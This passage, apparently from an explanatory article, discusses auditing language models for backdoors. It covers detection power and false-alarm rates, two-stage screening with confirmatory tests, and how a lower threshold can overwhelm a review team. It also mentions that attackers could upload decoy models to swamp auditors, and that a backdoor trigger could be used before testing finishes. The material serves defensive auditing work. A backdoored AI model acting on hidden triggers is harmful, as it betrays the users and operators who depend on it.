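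Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, their test for changes in behaviour detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, often after only hundreds of prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. But the test's null hypothesis is that behaviour hasn't changed, so a harmless update can also trigger an alarm. The user can set how much change to tolerate, but can only learn how much is normal by measuring other clean updates.

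### A cheap screen and a separate confirmation

An auditor can also reduce false flags by testing flagged models again. Suppose the screen of 1,000 models flags 9 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, as before, and a confirmatory test also has 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the two tests make independent errors, about 8 of the backdoored models and 2.5 of the clean ones remain flagged. The share of flagged models that are backdoored rises from 15% to 77%. The combined procedure has 81% power and a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the auditor runs the confirmatory test on about 59 models instead of 1,000.

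This result depends heavily on the confirmatory test's errors being independent of the first test's. If a fifth of the falsely flagged models have some harmless property that also triggers the confirmatory test, about 12 clean models remain flagged and only 41% of the remaining flags are correct. Repeating the same test with 19 new references is worse still. A clean model that ranked first once has a 51% chance of doing so again, so about half the false flags remain and only about a quarter of the remaining flags are correct.

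A second opinion on the same evidence has a similar weakness. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed one-page summaries of how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. Whether it wrongly flagged a clean update depended more on the page's contents than on random variation between reviews. Asking it to read the same page five times would therefore mostly repeat its mistakes.

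A confirmatory test should use fresh prompts and a different kind of measurement from the screen. Khilar's weight-based detector makes a good screen because it never runs the suspect model, and it runs the trusted base model only once, reusing the result for every suspect. It also suggests part of the trigger, which the auditor can complete and enter as a prompt. A harmless difference in learning rate could cause a false alarm in the weight test but is unlikely to make a particular phrase cause misbehaviour. Both tests could still flag a natural trojan.

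The screen's label shouldn't count as a finding by itself. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that marks models as suspicious if it finds an anomaly and as backdoored only if it also finds qualifying evidence of a harmful action. In an early test, it marked all five clean models as suspicious and none as backdoored. Users learn nothing from the "suspicious" label if every clean model gets it. Finding no false backdoor labels among five clean models is also compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 45% for that label.

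### How many false alarms one catch is worth

Suppose a lower threshold would raise the screen's power from 90% to 97% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. In the repository, the screen would then catch 0.7 more backdoored models on average and flag about 149 more clean ones. That is 212 extra false alarms for each additional backdoored model it catches, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than 212 times as much harm as a false alarm.

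For some models, a false-alarm rate above 5% is acceptable. If a model guards a hospital's network and checking a flag takes an hour, finding a backdoor that could shut the hospital down is worth 212 hours of work. Insisting on 5% there merely because it is the scientific convention would be reckless. A flag with a 15% chance of being right is also a large increase on a base rate of 1%, and few people would ignore that chance of disaster.

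The calculation assumes that somebody investigates every flag. Suppose the team has time for only 60. With the stricter threshold, it can check all 59 flags and find the 9 backdoored models among them. With the looser threshold, it faces about 208 flags and, if it picks 60 at random, finds only about 3 backdoored models, so the more sensitive audit catches fewer. Checking the highest-scoring models first would help, but the p-values can't provide that order if every flagged model outscored all 19 references, because the p-values would then be identical. An attacker could add to the backlog by uploading harmless models designed to look suspicious.

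Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to disable or ignore a detection system, as a University of Texas lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, warns. In its example, 1% of connections are attacks and the detector classifies both attacks and normal traffic correctly 90% of the time, so about 92% of its alarms are false. An operator who has checked 30 false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one. Similarly, people who no longer trust an audit because of its false alarms may miss real backdoors that it flags later.

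*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for further signals before responding, as a compromise in network security. An auditor can similarly keep a flagged model away from sensitive systems until the confirmatory test is finished. A false alarm then delays the model's use instead of causing it to be discarded, so the threshold for restricting the model can be low, but the threshold for discarding it or accusing its supplier should be much higher. Waiting is less safe if the model is already in use, because an attacker could use the trigger before the test is finished.
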